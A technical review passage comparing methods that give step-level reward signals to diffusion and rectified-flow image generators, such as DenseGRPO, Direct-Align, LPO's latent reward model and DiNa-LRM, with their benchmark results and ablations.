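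In DenseGRPO, the policy generates each training image with a stochastic sampler, which produces a series of noisy latents. Deng and colleagues run a deterministic sampler once from each noisy latent to get a clean latent, then decode it and score the image. The reward for a denoising step is the score from the latent after the step minus the score from the latent before it. Group-relative training then compares this gain with the gains at the same step for other images generated from the same prompt.

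The reward model therefore always scores a sharp image. But that image comes from one deterministic completion, and the stochastic policy could have reached many others. If users will later run the model with a deterministic sampler, as is normal for rectified-flow models, that completion is arguably the right one to score.

Deng and colleagues also varied the number of steps in each completion. With a single step, which amounts to the usual clean-image estimate, DenseGRPO did worse than Flow-GRPO, which gives every step the same final reward. Performance improved with two steps and again with all the remaining steps. Twenty training updates took 11 GPU-hours with one step, 13 with two and 19 with all the remaining steps, but the longest completions still gave the best result for the same training time.

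With the longer completions, DenseGRPO reached a PickScore of 24.64 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, against 23.31 for Flow-GRPO. GenEval rose from 95% to 97% and text accuracy from 92% to 95%. Part of the gain came from a second change. Deng and colleagues saw from the step rewards that nearly all samples lost reward at one late step, apparently because the sampler was adding too much noise there, so they adjusted the noise at each step. Without this adjustment, DenseGRPO still beat Flow-GRPO on PickScore. In the GenEval experiment, however, its score on a separate measure of image quality was 3.83, below Flow-GRPO's 4.01 and the original model's 4.07. Accurate step rewards therefore do not prevent reward hacking if the final reward leaves out something people care about, such as image quality.

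### Starting from a finished image and known noise

Reward-gradient methods can get a sharp image without a rollout. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds sampled noise ε to a finished latent z_0 to get z_t. Because ε is known, subtracting it from z_t recovers z_0 exactly, even when t is close to 1.

Exact recovery alone would teach the diffusion model nothing, because its prediction would have no effect on the picture. The method, Direct-Align, therefore removes most of the noise using the known ε and leaves a small share, Δ, to the network's prediction. Write v for the true velocity ε − z_0 and v_θ for the predicted one. The reconstruction then works out as

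ẑ_0 = z_0 + Δ (v − v_θ).

The ordinary clean-image estimate has the same form with t in place of Δ. In one setting that Shen and colleagues illustrate, t = 0.95 and Δ = 0.025, so the prediction error has 1/38 as much effect on the picture as it does in the ordinary estimate. They report that the coarse structure is visible after 5% of the denoising process, and that by 25% the reconstruction is almost indistinguishable from the original image.

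D²-Align, which Chen and colleagues propose to counter preference mode collapse, also starts from a clean image and known noise and trains at all noise levels. But the reconstruction formula in their paper subtracts the full predicted noise, which gives the ordinary one-step estimate. Starting from a known image does not keep that estimate sharp, because most of the noise subtracted would have to be the known noise.

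A sharp reconstruction gets a score close to the reward of the image that training started from. Even so, that score is not the value of z_t, because the same z_t could lead to many other images. Direct-Align adjusts the network using the gradient of the reward at the starting image. This gradient can help improve the lighting on a mug, but it provides little information about whether the mug should have been on the other side of the table.

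Shen and colleagues tested whether training at early steps reduces reward hacking. Annotators marked which images for 200 prompts were oversaturated, too smooth or lacking detail. Training only on the last quarter of the noise levels produced clearly more of these images than training only on the first quarter.

Direct-Align produced sharper pictures and raised the ImageReward score of FLUX.1-dev from 1.115 to 1.223, but the share of images that human raters called excellent overall fell from 5.3% to 3.9%. That share rose to 29.4% when Shen and colleagues also changed the reward to the difference between an image's scores for a desirable and an undesirable description. Most of the improvement in human ratings therefore seems to come from the new reward. Direct-Align needed only 16 GPU-hours of training, compared with 480 for DanceGRPO.

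### Linking each step to the finished image

*Preference Alignment for Diffusion Model via Explicit Denoised Distribution Estimation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents DDE, a method that builds on Diffusion-DPO and uses human-labelled pairs of finished images instead of a reward model. DDE estimates the probability that the diffusion model will produce each finished image, given an intermediate noisy latent z_t.

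Computing that probability exactly would require the whole denoising sequence. DDE splits the sequence at t. For the steps from pure noise down to z_t, it uses the known distribution of noisy latents that lead to the finished image, with a correction learned during training. For the rest, it jumps from z_t straight to a clean-image estimate in one pass of the network. Let e_θ be the squared distance between that estimate and the actual finished latent, and e_ref the same distance for the frozen original model. The loss is

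−log σ(β([e_ref − e_θ]_winner − [e_ref − e_θ]_loser + C_t)),

where C_t collects the corrections for the noisier steps. Training makes the model better at recovering the preferred image from its noisy version, relative to the rejected one.

Blur in the estimate does not mislead a reward model here, because none scores the estimate as an image. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that one pass from a very noisy latent usually gives an unclear image, but argue that only the relative difference between the preferred and rejected images matters. Like Diffusion-DPO, DDE still assumes that a noisy version of the preferred image is worth learning from at every step.

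The corrections grow towards the clean end, and the weight on the squared distances grows towards the noisy end. Either can push the sigmoid into its flat region, where the gradient is small, so DDE learns mostly from the middle steps. A simpler experiment weakly supports this emphasis. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training only on timesteps 200 to 700 of 1,000 gave a CLIP score of 0.332, against 0.331 for all timesteps and 0.320 without training. Full DDE reached 0.341. When Shi and colleagues applied the preference directly to z_t instead of the estimated final image, the score fell to 0.317, slightly below the untrained model's.

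### Steering with decoded estimates

The same choice arises in methods that steer generation. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) was developed for inverse problems, such as recovering an image from a blurred or incomplete measurement y. At each step the sampler needs the gradient of log p(y | z_t), which would push the sample towards images that fit the measurement. Computing p(y | z_t) means averaging p(y | z_0) over every finished image that z_t could become. *Sequential Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that DPS replaces those images with the single clean-image estimate.

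The problem has the same form as reward steering. If the reward is log p(y | z_0), then log p(y | z_t) is exactly the soft value, and DPS approximates it by the reward of the estimated z_0. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) identifies the resulting error as a Jensen gap and adds that small step-by-step updates make large corrections difficult. The original analysis of DPS bounds the error in the probability, but *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) objects that the sampler follows the gradient, whose error the bound does not cover. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves that no method, however good its approximation, can sample correctly in reasonable time for every problem of this kind, although many practical cases may be easier.

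Feynman-Kac steering needs no gradients. Singhal and colleagues generate several images at once, called particles. At a few chosen steps, they decode each particle's clean-image estimate, score it with ImageReward and resample the particles, which tends to duplicate promising ones and drop weak ones. The resampling weights can depend on the latest rise in score, the highest score so far or the sum of the scores.

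The weights along each path must multiply to exp(λr), where r is the reward of the finished image. A final correction ensures this regardless of the intermediate scores. With enough particles, the method therefore samples from the correct reward-weighted distribution even if those scores are poor. However, a bad early score can permanently eliminate the best candidate when there are only four particles.

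For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the results with four particles were:

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 0.448 | 0.187 | 2.4 s |
| Best of four finished images | 0.524 | 0.737 | not reported |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 0.546 | 0.898 | 8.1 s |
| Gradient steering, one sample | 0.45 | 0.668 | 20 s |

On both measures, generating four complete images and keeping the best gives about three quarters of steering's improvement over a single sample, and the rest comes from using intermediate scores. On SDXL, the GenEval scores were 0.557 for one sample, 0.635 for the best of four and 0.649 with steering, so the extra benefit was smaller. Decoded estimates are good enough to improve the selection, but most of the gain comes from having more images to choose from.

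### The price of an unbiased score

Rollouts take the most compute early in generation, where they would also help most. An early latent has almost every denoising step still to go, and its clean-image estimate is blurriest and its layout least settled. Near the end, a rollout takes only a few steps, but the clean-image estimate is usually adequate by then. Generators that need only a few steps would narrow the difference in compute, though a stochastic policy would still need several completions to give a reliable average.

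When a generator takes dozens of steps, methods that score decoded images have to use compute for the extra passes, accept a biased score while the layout forms, or, like SPO, leave the early steps out of step-level training.

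## Latent preference optimisation

SPO works step by step, but it leaves the noisiest quarter of denoising untrained because its preference model, an adapted CLIP network, scores blurred estimates badly. Zhang, Da and colleagues proposed latent preference optimisation (LPO) in *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025). LPO replaces the CLIP network with a diffusion model's pretrained denoising network, which already works on noisy latents. They turn this network into a latent reward model (LRM) and use its scores to train a diffusion model without running the decoder.

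The idea relies on features that a denoising network learns in pretraining. The network processes captioned latents at every noise level, and it can predict the noise well only if its internal features capture something about what the picture contains and where. Those features might also help to predict which picture people will prefer.

### How the reward model computes a score

LRM computes its score in three steps:

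1. Run the diffusion network on z_t with the timestep and the prompt, and pool its internal features into a single visual vector.
2. Use the diffusion model's text encoder to turn the prompt into a text vector.
3. Multiply the two vectors together as a dot product and scale the result by a number τ.

CLIP compares images and captions in the same way, and τ starts at CLIP's initial value of about 14.3. The calculation needs neither a clean-image estimate nor a decoded image.

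CLIP, however, learned by matching images to captions, and a diffusion model did not. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model built on diffusion features tends to overfit to how a picture looks and neglect whether it fits the prompt. Their remedy borrows from classifier-free guidance. The network computes its visual features with the prompt (f_c) and without it (f_u), and LRM uses

f = f_u + g (f_c − f_u).

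With g = 1, this is f_c. With g = 7.5, the chosen value, a feature that is 1.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it becomes 2.5, so whatever depends on the prompt counts for much more in the score.

The effect on the final generator is moderate. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with the resulting reward models, raising g from 1 to 7.5 increased its GenEval score from 46.6% to 48.4% and its PickScore from 21.51 to 21.69, but lowered a separate aesthetic score from 6.05 to 5.95. Raising g to 10 brought no further benefit.

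The training data come from Pick-a-Pic, the same collection of about 584,000 human comparisons that PickScore was trained on. Training encodes both finished images in each pair, adds noise at the same level to both latents, and keeps the human label. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), with r now a function of the noisy latent, the timestep and the prompt.

On almost clean latents, LRM is more accurate than ImageReward but less accurate than PickScore. Its pairwise accuracy on Pick-a-Pic's validation and test pairs is 65.5% when built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 67.4% when built on SDXL, compared with 62.7% for ImageReward and 71.9% for PickScore. Oddly, both versions do better with a little noise, reaching 67.2% and 69.3% at timestep 200 of 1,000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that slight noise activates the network's features better, which is plausible,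 since a denoising network has little to remove from an almost clean latent.

### Filtering the preference pairs

Keeping the label after adding noise is a shortcut. People comparing two images for "a cup left of an umbrella" might prefer image A, which has beautifully rendered glaze and fabric but puts the cup on the wrong side, to image B, which has the right arrangement but clumsy textures. Noise destroys fine texture first, so at a high noise level only the arrangement is still visible. B is better at that level, but A is still labelled the winner.

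Zhang and colleagues therefore drop many of the pairs before training. Their filter compares the winner and loser on automatic measures of aesthetics and text match, and keeps a pair only if the image people preferred also does well on these. If the winner is better in several respects, it should still be better in those that remain detectable after noise is added. The strictest of the three versions they tried requires the winner to score higher on every measure, and the other two allow it to score somewhat lower than the loser on aesthetics.

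The ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows how much this choice matters. The first two numeric columns show how the reward model's score gaps on Pick-a-Pic pairs correlate with those of an aesthetic scorer and of CLIP. The other three describe the generator after training.

| Filter | Correlation with aesthetics | Correlation with CLIP | Aesthetic score | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
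| None | 0.13 | 0.23 | 5.77 | 45.7% | 21.49 |
| Strict on aesthetics | 0.49 | 0.10 | 6.39 | 45.8% | 21.61 |
| Moderate (chosen) | 0.11 | 0.36 | 5.95 | 48.4% | 21.69 |
| Lenient | −0.12 | 0.45 | 5.75 | 48.6% | 21.47 |

The filter evidently changes what the reward model rewards, as well as removing labels that noise has made invalid. The strict version produces a reward model that gives a good deal of weight to beauty and little to the prompt, while the lenient version produces one that scores the uglier picture slightly higher. Choosing the moderate version means choosing a balance between the two. Pixel scorers determine that balance, because the filter evaluates only finished images and never checks whether a label holds at a particular noise level.

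One can also argue for keeping the doubtful pairs. If the aim is to predict how good the finished picture will be, the label on the finished picture is the right target. A pair won on texture then only adds randomness at high noise, where the network cannot detect the texture. That randomness should average out over enough pairs, and it becomes a bias only if people's reasons for choosing are systematically linked with the layout.

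Later work has gone beyond the filter. Liu and colleagues assume that comparisons become less certain as the noise level rises, and *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the ranking of two samples can depend on the timestep at which a model scores them.

### The training loop

For each of about 4,000 prompts, LPO runs 20 denoising steps, at timesteps 950, 900 and so on down to 0. At each step it samples four candidates and pairs the best with the worst, as SPO does, but it uses the trained LRM to score the latents directly. It then applies a softmax to each pair's two scores and adds the pair to the training set only if the resulting values differ by more than a threshold.

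The diffusion model then trains on these pairs with the same step-level loss as SPO.

For scores a and b, the difference between the shares is

(e^a − e^b) / (e^a + e^b).

Suppose the best candidate scores 1.2 and the worst 0.2. Their shares are 0.73 and 0.27, so the gap is 0.46, which passes a threshold of 0.35 but not one of 0.5. Under Bradley–Terry, the shares are also each candidate's predicted probability of beating the other. A threshold of 0.35 therefore requires the best candidate to have at least a 67.5% predicted chance of winning, and a threshold of 0.5 requires at least 75%.

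A high threshold gives cleaner pairs but fewer of them. A constant one causes trouble near the end of denoising, where the sampler adds so little randomness that the four candidates are nearly identical and hardly any pair gets through. LPO therefore ties the threshold to s_t, the standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds at that step:

threshold = h_min + (h_max − h_min) · (s_t − s_min) / (s_max − s_min).

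For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the threshold rises from 0.35 at the smallest s_t to 0.5 at the largest, and for SDXL it rises from 0.45 to 0.6. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pair with a gap of 0.46 would pass the threshold when s_t is in about the lower three quarters of its range.

Varying the threshold helps only slightly. With a constant threshold of 0.5, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got the same GenEval score, 48.4%, and an ImageReward score of 0.609 instead of 0.659. The results are similarly insensitive to β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Values of 100 and 500 gave almost the same PickScore. The penalty severely limited improvement only at 5,000, where the PickScore was 20.95.

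Skipping the decoder makes each step much faster. On one A100 GPU, a denoising step takes 0.019 seconds and scoring a candidate takes 0.005, so drawing and scoring four candidates takes about 0.04 seconds. SPO also has to run the denoising network again for each candidate and decode the result, so its steps take about six times as long.

The four candidates in the loop come from the same Gaussian distribution, so they share a mean and differ only in the sampled noise. LRM was trained on pairs of entirely different pictures, but in the loop it has to predict which of several noise draws, added to the same half-finished picture, will lead to a better image. Accuracy on Pick-a-Pic pairs is weak evidence that it can do this. A direct test would finish the image many times from both the chosen winner and the chosen loser and compare the average rewards.

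### Results against SPO and Diffusion-DPO

Zhang and colleagues ran their own evaluation of the published versions of the competing models, using 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts for the preference and aesthetic scores and 20 denoising steps throughout. The hours include time spent training the reward model.

| Generator | Training | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GenEval | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
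| SD 1.5 | None | 20.56 | 0.008 | 5.47 | 42.6% | – |
| SD 1.5 | Diffusion-DPO | 20.99 | 0.302 | 5.60 | 43.8% | 240 |
| SD 1.5 | SPO | 21.22 | 0.168 | 5.93 | 40.5% | 80 |
| SD 1.5 | LPO | 21.69 | 0.659 | 5.95 | 48.4% | 23 |
| SDXL | None | 21.65 | 0.478 | 5.92 | 49.4% | – |
| SDXL | Diffusion-DPO | 22.22 | 0.853 | 5.94 | 57.8% | 2,560 |
| SDXL | SPO | 22.70 | 0.995 | 6.34 | 50.5% | 234 |
| SDXL | LPO | 22.86 | 1.217 | 6.36 | 59.3% | 92 |

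LPO comes first on every quality measure for both generators. Its lead is large on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where SPO had improved the look of the images but slightly worsened their match to the prompt, and LPO improves both. Its lead on SDXL is less certain. Its GenEval lead over Diffusion-DPO is 1.5 points, which could be sampling noise, and shrinks to 0.9 with 50 denoising steps. Its PickScore lead over SPO depends on which measurement of SPO is used, since SPO's own paper reported 23.06 for SDXL, above LPO's 22.86. SPO had released no evaluation code, so the new figures come from a reconstruction of its setup.

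The saving in compute is more certain. LPO takes 23 hours on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 15 for the reward model and 8 for training the generator, so anyone who reuses the reward model needs about a third of the total. The exact ratio to Diffusion-DPO is uncertain because the SPO paper reports 384 hours for that method instead of 240, but LPO takes less than a tenth of the hours with either figure.

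Early steps settle an image's layout, but LPO improved the positions of objects only slightly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of correct images rose from 37% to 55% for prompts with two objects and from 35% to 41% for counting, but from 3.8% to 7.0% for positions, such as one object to the left of another. On SDXL, the share for positions rose from 9.3% to 14.0%. Flow-GRPO raised it from 24% to 99% on a newer model, using GenEval itself as the reward and scoring only finished images. The comparison is unfair to LPO, which used a weaker generator and general preference data, but it shows that access to the early steps is not enough if the reward is only weakly sensitive to left and right.

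Zhang and colleagues also asked five expert evaluators to score images from the three methods for 200 prompts. LPO beat SPO and Diffusion-DPO on overall preference, visual appeal and prompt match, but its advantage on prompt match was less pronounced than on GenEval. The researchers attributed this to the prompts, which were not written to test prompt match.

The reward model can also be used outside LPO. In a preliminary experiment, feeding its scores into a group-relative method that compares the four candidates at each step gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an aesthetic score of 6.09, higher than with LPO, but a lower GenEval score of 45.9%. This method took 64 hours, compared with 8 for LPO.

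### The noisiest steps do most of the work

The most interesting result on the mismatch between policy and reward comes from training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only part of the denoising process. Each of the four narrow ranges below covers five of the 20 steps.

| Timesteps trained (of 1,000) | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.05 | 5.47 | 42.6% |
| 0–200 | 23.61 | 5.43 | 40.1% |
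| 250–450 | 25.37 | 5.53 | 43.0% |
| 500–700 | 25.16 | 5.74 | 44.4% |
| 750–950 | 27.64 | 5.85 | 48.3% |
| 0–950 | 27.86 | 5.95 | 48.4% |

Training on the five noisiest steps alone gives nearly all of the GenEval improvement and about four fifths of the aesthetic improvement. Training on the five cleanest steps makes the model slightly worse. In SPO, by contrast, including the noisy steps left the model worse than no training at all.

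This result is partly due to the training loop, because even with the lower threshold, fewer pairs qualify near the clean end and those steps get less training. The candidates there also differ only in fine detail, so choosing among them cannot change the composition. The table shows that LRM's scores at high noise are useful for training, unlike those of SPO's preference model. Given these differences between steps, however, it doesn't prove that LRM scores noisy latents more accurately than clean ones. Training on all steps still produces images with richer detail than training on the 750–950 range.

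Zhang and colleagues also tested whether LRM uses the timestep by setting its timestep input to 0 for every latent, whatever the noise level. The trained generator's GenEval score fell to 32.2% and its PickScore to 19.64, both far below the untrained model's. Removing the timestep input from SPO's preference model did much less harm, but the two tests are not quite comparable. SPO's model was retrained without the input, whereas LRM received a false value that its backbone had never been trained on with so much noise. A denoising network given such a mismatched input will produce poor features for any purpose.

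### One reward model per autoencoder

Unlike a pixel reward model, LRM can score only latents from the autoencoder it was trained with, because different autoencoders decode the same latent into different images.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by using the reward model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to train Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same autoencoder, and SDXL, which has a different one.

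| Generator | | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | Before | 20.92 | 0.306 | 25.49 | 48.6% |
| SD 2.1 | After | 21.76 | 0.798 | 28.61 | 56.0% |
| SDXL | Before | 21.65 | 0.478 | 26.05 | 49.4% |
| SDXL | After | 20.82 | 0.392 | 26.69 | 40.9% |

Stable Diffusion 2.1 improved on every measure, so a weaker model can supply the reward for a stronger one. But SDXL lost more than eight points on GenEval. This failure is easy to miss because the network still scores the foreign latents without an error. Its HPSv2.1 score rose slightly, so a developer who watched only that score would have concluded that training had worked.

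The latents in this test differ in size as well as in meaning, because SDXL trains at 1,024 pixels a side and the reward model was trained at 512. Some of the damage may come from the size difference, but either way a new autoencoder needs a new reward model.

For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a rectified-flow transformer with 16-channel latents, Zhang and colleagues built a new reward model. They took visual features from the 18th layer of the network and made the sampler stochastic so that it could produce different candidates. LPO raised the model's PickScore from 21.74 to 22.29 and its ImageReward from 0.953 to 1.131. GenEval rose only from 67.3% to 68.6%, and the share of images with the right colour on the right object fell from 58.8% to 54.8%. They attribute the weaker results to the training images, which come from older and weaker generators. Preferences between such images may teach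 little to a model that already produces better ones.

### Where the improvement comes from

Scoring latents instead of images may not fully explain LPO's lead over SPO, because LPO also uses filtered training pairs, guided features, a varying threshold, a wider range of timesteps and a diffusion backbone instead of CLIP. The ablations separate the effects of some of these differences.

Without the filter, so that both methods learn from the same pairs, LPO still beats SPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in PickScore (21.49 against 21.22) and GenEval (45.7% against 40.5%). The filter therefore accounts for about a third of the full method's GenEval lead. SPO has a higher aesthetic score than unfiltered LPO, 5.93 against 5.77.

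Removing the noisiest steps has a bigger effect. When LPO keeps the filter but trains only on timesteps 0–700, close to the range SPO uses, it reaches a PickScore of 21.02 and an aesthetic score of 5.77, both lower than SPO's. It still leads on ImageReward (0.309 against 0.168) and GenEval (44.9% against 40.5%). Most of LPO's gains come from the noisiest timesteps, where SPO cannot train. Where a decoded estimate is reasonably sharp, the latent scorer has no general advantage in quality, and an adapted PickScore model is arguably the better choice for looks.

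That is good evidence that pretraining on noise deals with the second of the three gaps, the reward model's unfamiliarity with half-finished inputs. It is weaker evidence on whether latents are essential. A diffusion model that denoised pixels directly would also have learned to handle noise, and a reward model built on its features might do just as well, although working in latents is certainly faster.

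The third gap, between how good a noisy latent looks and how good an image the policy will produce from it, remains open. LRM is trained on forward-noised latents, made by adding noise to existing images, but during optimisation it scores visited latents, which the policy produces. Its training doesn't depend on which policy will finish the image. The success with Stable Diffusion 2.1 suggests that a general score like this is good enough to bring sizeable gains, at least for models that start from a low level, but doesn't show how much better a score tailored to the policy would be.

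PickScore and LRM were both trained on Pick-a-Pic, so a generator trained on LRM's scores has an advantage when evaluated with PickScore. Zhang and colleagues also trained an LRM on HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, without retuning. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better on the metric that shared the LRM's training data: it scored 28.93 on HPSv2.1 and 21.24 on PickScore with the HPDv2 version, compared with 27.86 and 21.69 with the Pick-a-Pic version.

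GenEval is less exposed to this problem because it relies on an object detector. The HPDv2 version scored 47.3% on it, against 42.6% before training, so the improvement in prompt following persists when the preference data change. I would put more weight on that result and on the human evaluation than on any of the preference scores.

Another limit is that the table of results includes only one reinforcement-learning method that scores finished images, the 2023 algorithm DDPO, whose PickScore of 21.06 comes from the SPO paper. The table omits Flow-GRPO and methods like DenseGRPO that finish the image before scoring it. LPO clearly beats the other step-level method in the table on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the results don't show whether step-level scores beat a well-tuned group-relative method with the same compute.

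### Use in few-step generators

*Flash-DMD* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also uses LRM outside its original setting. It compresses SDXL by distillation into a generator that needs only four denoising steps, then uses LRM's scores to improve that generator.

Few-step generators are prone to reward hacking. Earlier attempts to train them on preferences scored clean images, and the trained models' images tended to look like oil paintings or lose detail. Chen and colleagues attribute this to gradients that reach only the low-noise steps, where a model can raise its score through colour and surface finish but cannot change the image's layout. They chose LRM to score the early steps because it takes noisy latents and the timestep as input.

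Their procedure draws four candidates at each of the two noisiest steps, timesteps 999 and 749, takes the best and worst by LRM's score, and applies the step-level loss. They leave out the two later steps because candidates drawn there differ little in layout or detail. Distillation training continues between these updates and keeps pulling the generator back towards the original SDXL's distribution of images.

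The ablations compare this joint training with LPO applied after distillation, using 10,000 captions from the COCO image collection. The joint runs in this table make five LRM updates for each distillation update. MPS is another preference model, and the PickScore and HPSv2 values are multiplied by 100.

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.951 | 23.22 | 29.6 | 12.67 |
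| LPO afterwards | 0.980 | 23.45 | 28.8 | 12.69 |
| Joint, noisiest steps | 0.981 | 23.45 | 29.0 | 12.76 |
| Joint, all steps | 0.942 | 23.31 | 29.3 | 12.80 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that joint training works better than applying LPO afterwards, and that training on only the noisiest steps works better than training on all steps. The results support both conclusions only weakly. Joint training is ahead by very small margins on ImageReward and PickScore. Training on all steps does worse on those two measures but better on HPSv2 and MPS.

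Chen and colleagues' final model, which adds a loss that compares its pictures with real photographs, reaches an ImageReward of 1.000 and an MPS of 12.81. Its second stage took 12 hours on an H20 GPU, whereas LPO on SDXL took 92 hours on A100s, including 52 to train the reward model. Chen and colleagues could reuse that reward model because their generator has SDXL's autoencoder.

They also found that images from the LPO-trained SDXL model looked oversmoothed despite good scores. They suspect reward hacking, because LPO trains only on the reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model, without comparing outputs to real images. This is a judgment by eye from a competing group, and the HPSv2 scores of their own models give it mixed support. Every four-step version they trained with LRM scored lower than the distilled model it started from, and the score fell further as LRM's share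 of the updates grew: 29.5 with one LRM update per distillation update, 29.0 with five and 28.7 with ten. However, their eight-step generator's score rose from 29.8 to 29.9 after 3,000 training steps with LRM and to 30.0 after 6,000.

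## Carrying a preference between finished images over to noisy ones

People label finished images, but a latent reward model has to learn from noisy versions of them. Noise removes part of what people judged, so the label becomes less reliable as t rises. LRM therefore filters out doubtful pairs before training. Other designs keep nearly all the labels and differ in how reliable they assume each one is at a given noise level.

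Suppose that at t = 0.7 the layout of two pictures is still visible but their textures are not, and that layout decides 60% of people's choices and texture the other 40%. A model that always picks the better layout will match people's choices in the 60% and, by chance, in half of the rest, so its confidence at that noise level should be 80%.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can learn this without corrected labels. A score gap of 1.39 corresponds to 80% confidence, so with enough pairs, a model that takes t as an input should learn gaps of about that size. The argument for correcting the label is that, with limited data, the model may instead fit the labels using chance patterns in the noise.

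### An error term that grows with the noise

Liu and colleagues build the loss of certainty into their reward model, DiNa-LRM (diffusion-native latent reward model), which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They start from the Thurstone model, a description of human comparisons that dates from the 1920s. It treats the quality that a person perceives in an image as a true score r plus a Gaussian error with variance s². The person prefers whichever image seems better at that moment. Since each image has its own error, the variance of the difference is 2s², and

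P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2s²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The curve has nearly the same shape as the one in Bradley–Terry. The useful addition is s, which determines how large a score gap has to be before it means much.

In DiNa-LRM the error variance rises with the noise level:

s²(t) = 2t² + 0.01.

This is the form for rectified-flow models. For older diffusion models, the weight of the noise in z_t replaces t. Liu and colleagues chose the constants by experiment. For a score gap of 0.2, the formula gives:

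| Noise level t | Error variance s² | Confidence that A wins | Gap needed for 92% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 92% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 68% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 58% | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | 55% | 2.27 |

The larger variance also weakens the training signal from noisy pairs. When two images have equal scores, the loss pushes the scores apart about seven times as hard at t = 0 as at t = 0.5.

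The loss is 1 − √p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the image people preferred. It cannot exceed 1, so a mislabelled pair has a limited effect. But it also favours predictions that exaggerate the preference. If 70% of people would choose A, the average loss is smallest when the model predicts 84%. The percentages in the table are therefore better understood as a way of weighting the training data than as forecasts of how people would vote.

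The network can also partly cancel the correction, because it receives t and can produce larger scores at high noise. Liu and colleagues found that, on 1,000 pairs from the test set of HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, the average score gap between the preferred and rejected images rose from 0.27 at t = 0.01 to 1.41 at t = 0.8. This is about a fivefold increase, while the standard deviation of the error rises elevenfold. For a pair with the average gap, the model's confidence falls only from 97% to 81%. DiNa-LRM's scores therefore have a different scale at each noise level, and a method that compares them across levels would first have to rescale them.

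The formula discounts all pairs equally at a given t by assigning them the same error variance, even though preferences based on layout stay informative at higher noise levels than those based on texture. LRM's filter, by contrast, distinguishes between pairs but not between noise levels.

### How DiNa-LRM computes a score

DiNa-LRM uses the first 12 transformer blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as its backbone and never runs the decoder:

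1. Add noise to the latent up to level t.
2. Run the 12 blocks on z_t, t and the prompt, and collect the visual and text features after blocks 4, 8 and 12.
3. Rescale and shift these features by amounts that depend on t, then merge them.
4. Let four learned query vectors gather information from the merged features through attention, and turn the average of the four results into a single score.

Liu and colleagues trained it for one pass over about 800,000 comparisons from HPDv3, on eight GPUs. They adapted the backbone only through small added matrices. Freezing it completely lowered the average accuracy by 1.2 points, and replacing the queries with plain averaging lowered it by half a point. The depth of the backbone mattered more, with accuracy rising from 68.1% with eight blocks to 72.8% with 20. A bigger generator did not help, as the version built on FLUX.1-dev reached 69.9% even though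 that model has 12 billion parameters and the smaller generator has about 2 billion.

DiNa-LRM's training adds the same noise to both images in a pair. The difference between the two noisy latents is then exactly (1 − t) times the difference between the clean ones, and neither image can look better because it received more favorable noise. Like LRM, however, DiNa-LRM is not trained to compare candidates that differ only in the sampler's noise.

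Because the score depends on the noise draw, Liu and colleagues also scored each of the 1,000 pairs ten times. On average, 2.3% of the draws at t = 0.4 and 6.3% at t = 0.8 disagreed with the majority ranking for the pair. The rankings are therefore stable across noise draws, but this doesn't show that they are correct.

### Accuracy on finished images

To score a finished latent, DiNa-LRM first adds noise to it, normally up to t = 0.4. Accuracy is highest between about t = 0.3 and t = 0.7. LRM also did better with a little noise than with none. Liu and colleagues suggest that features at middle noise levels balance meaning and detail better.

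Different noise levels bring out different aspects of a picture, so DiNa-LRM can also combine several levels. It makes noisy versions of the latent at t = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, runs the backbone on each, and passes all the features to the scoring head together. This takes three backbone passes instead of one. The table shows pairwise accuracy in per cent on four test sets.

| Reward model | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | GenAI-Bench | Average |
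|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRM (SDXL) | 60.4 | 71.2 | 53.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, one noise level | 60.3 | 82.1 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 71.5 |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | 61.8 | 84.3 | 74.9 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |

DiNa-LRM comes within a few points of HPSv3, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. Its ten-point lead over LRM may come from the training data. LRM learned from Pick-a-Pic, whose images come from older generators, and it scores barely above chance on HPDv3, the dataset DiNa-LRM trained on. On the ImageReward test set, the two models score about the same. DiNa-LRM's newer backbone doesn't explain the lead, because a version built on SDXL, the backbone LRM uses, averages 71.6%.

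### How much the variance formula contributes

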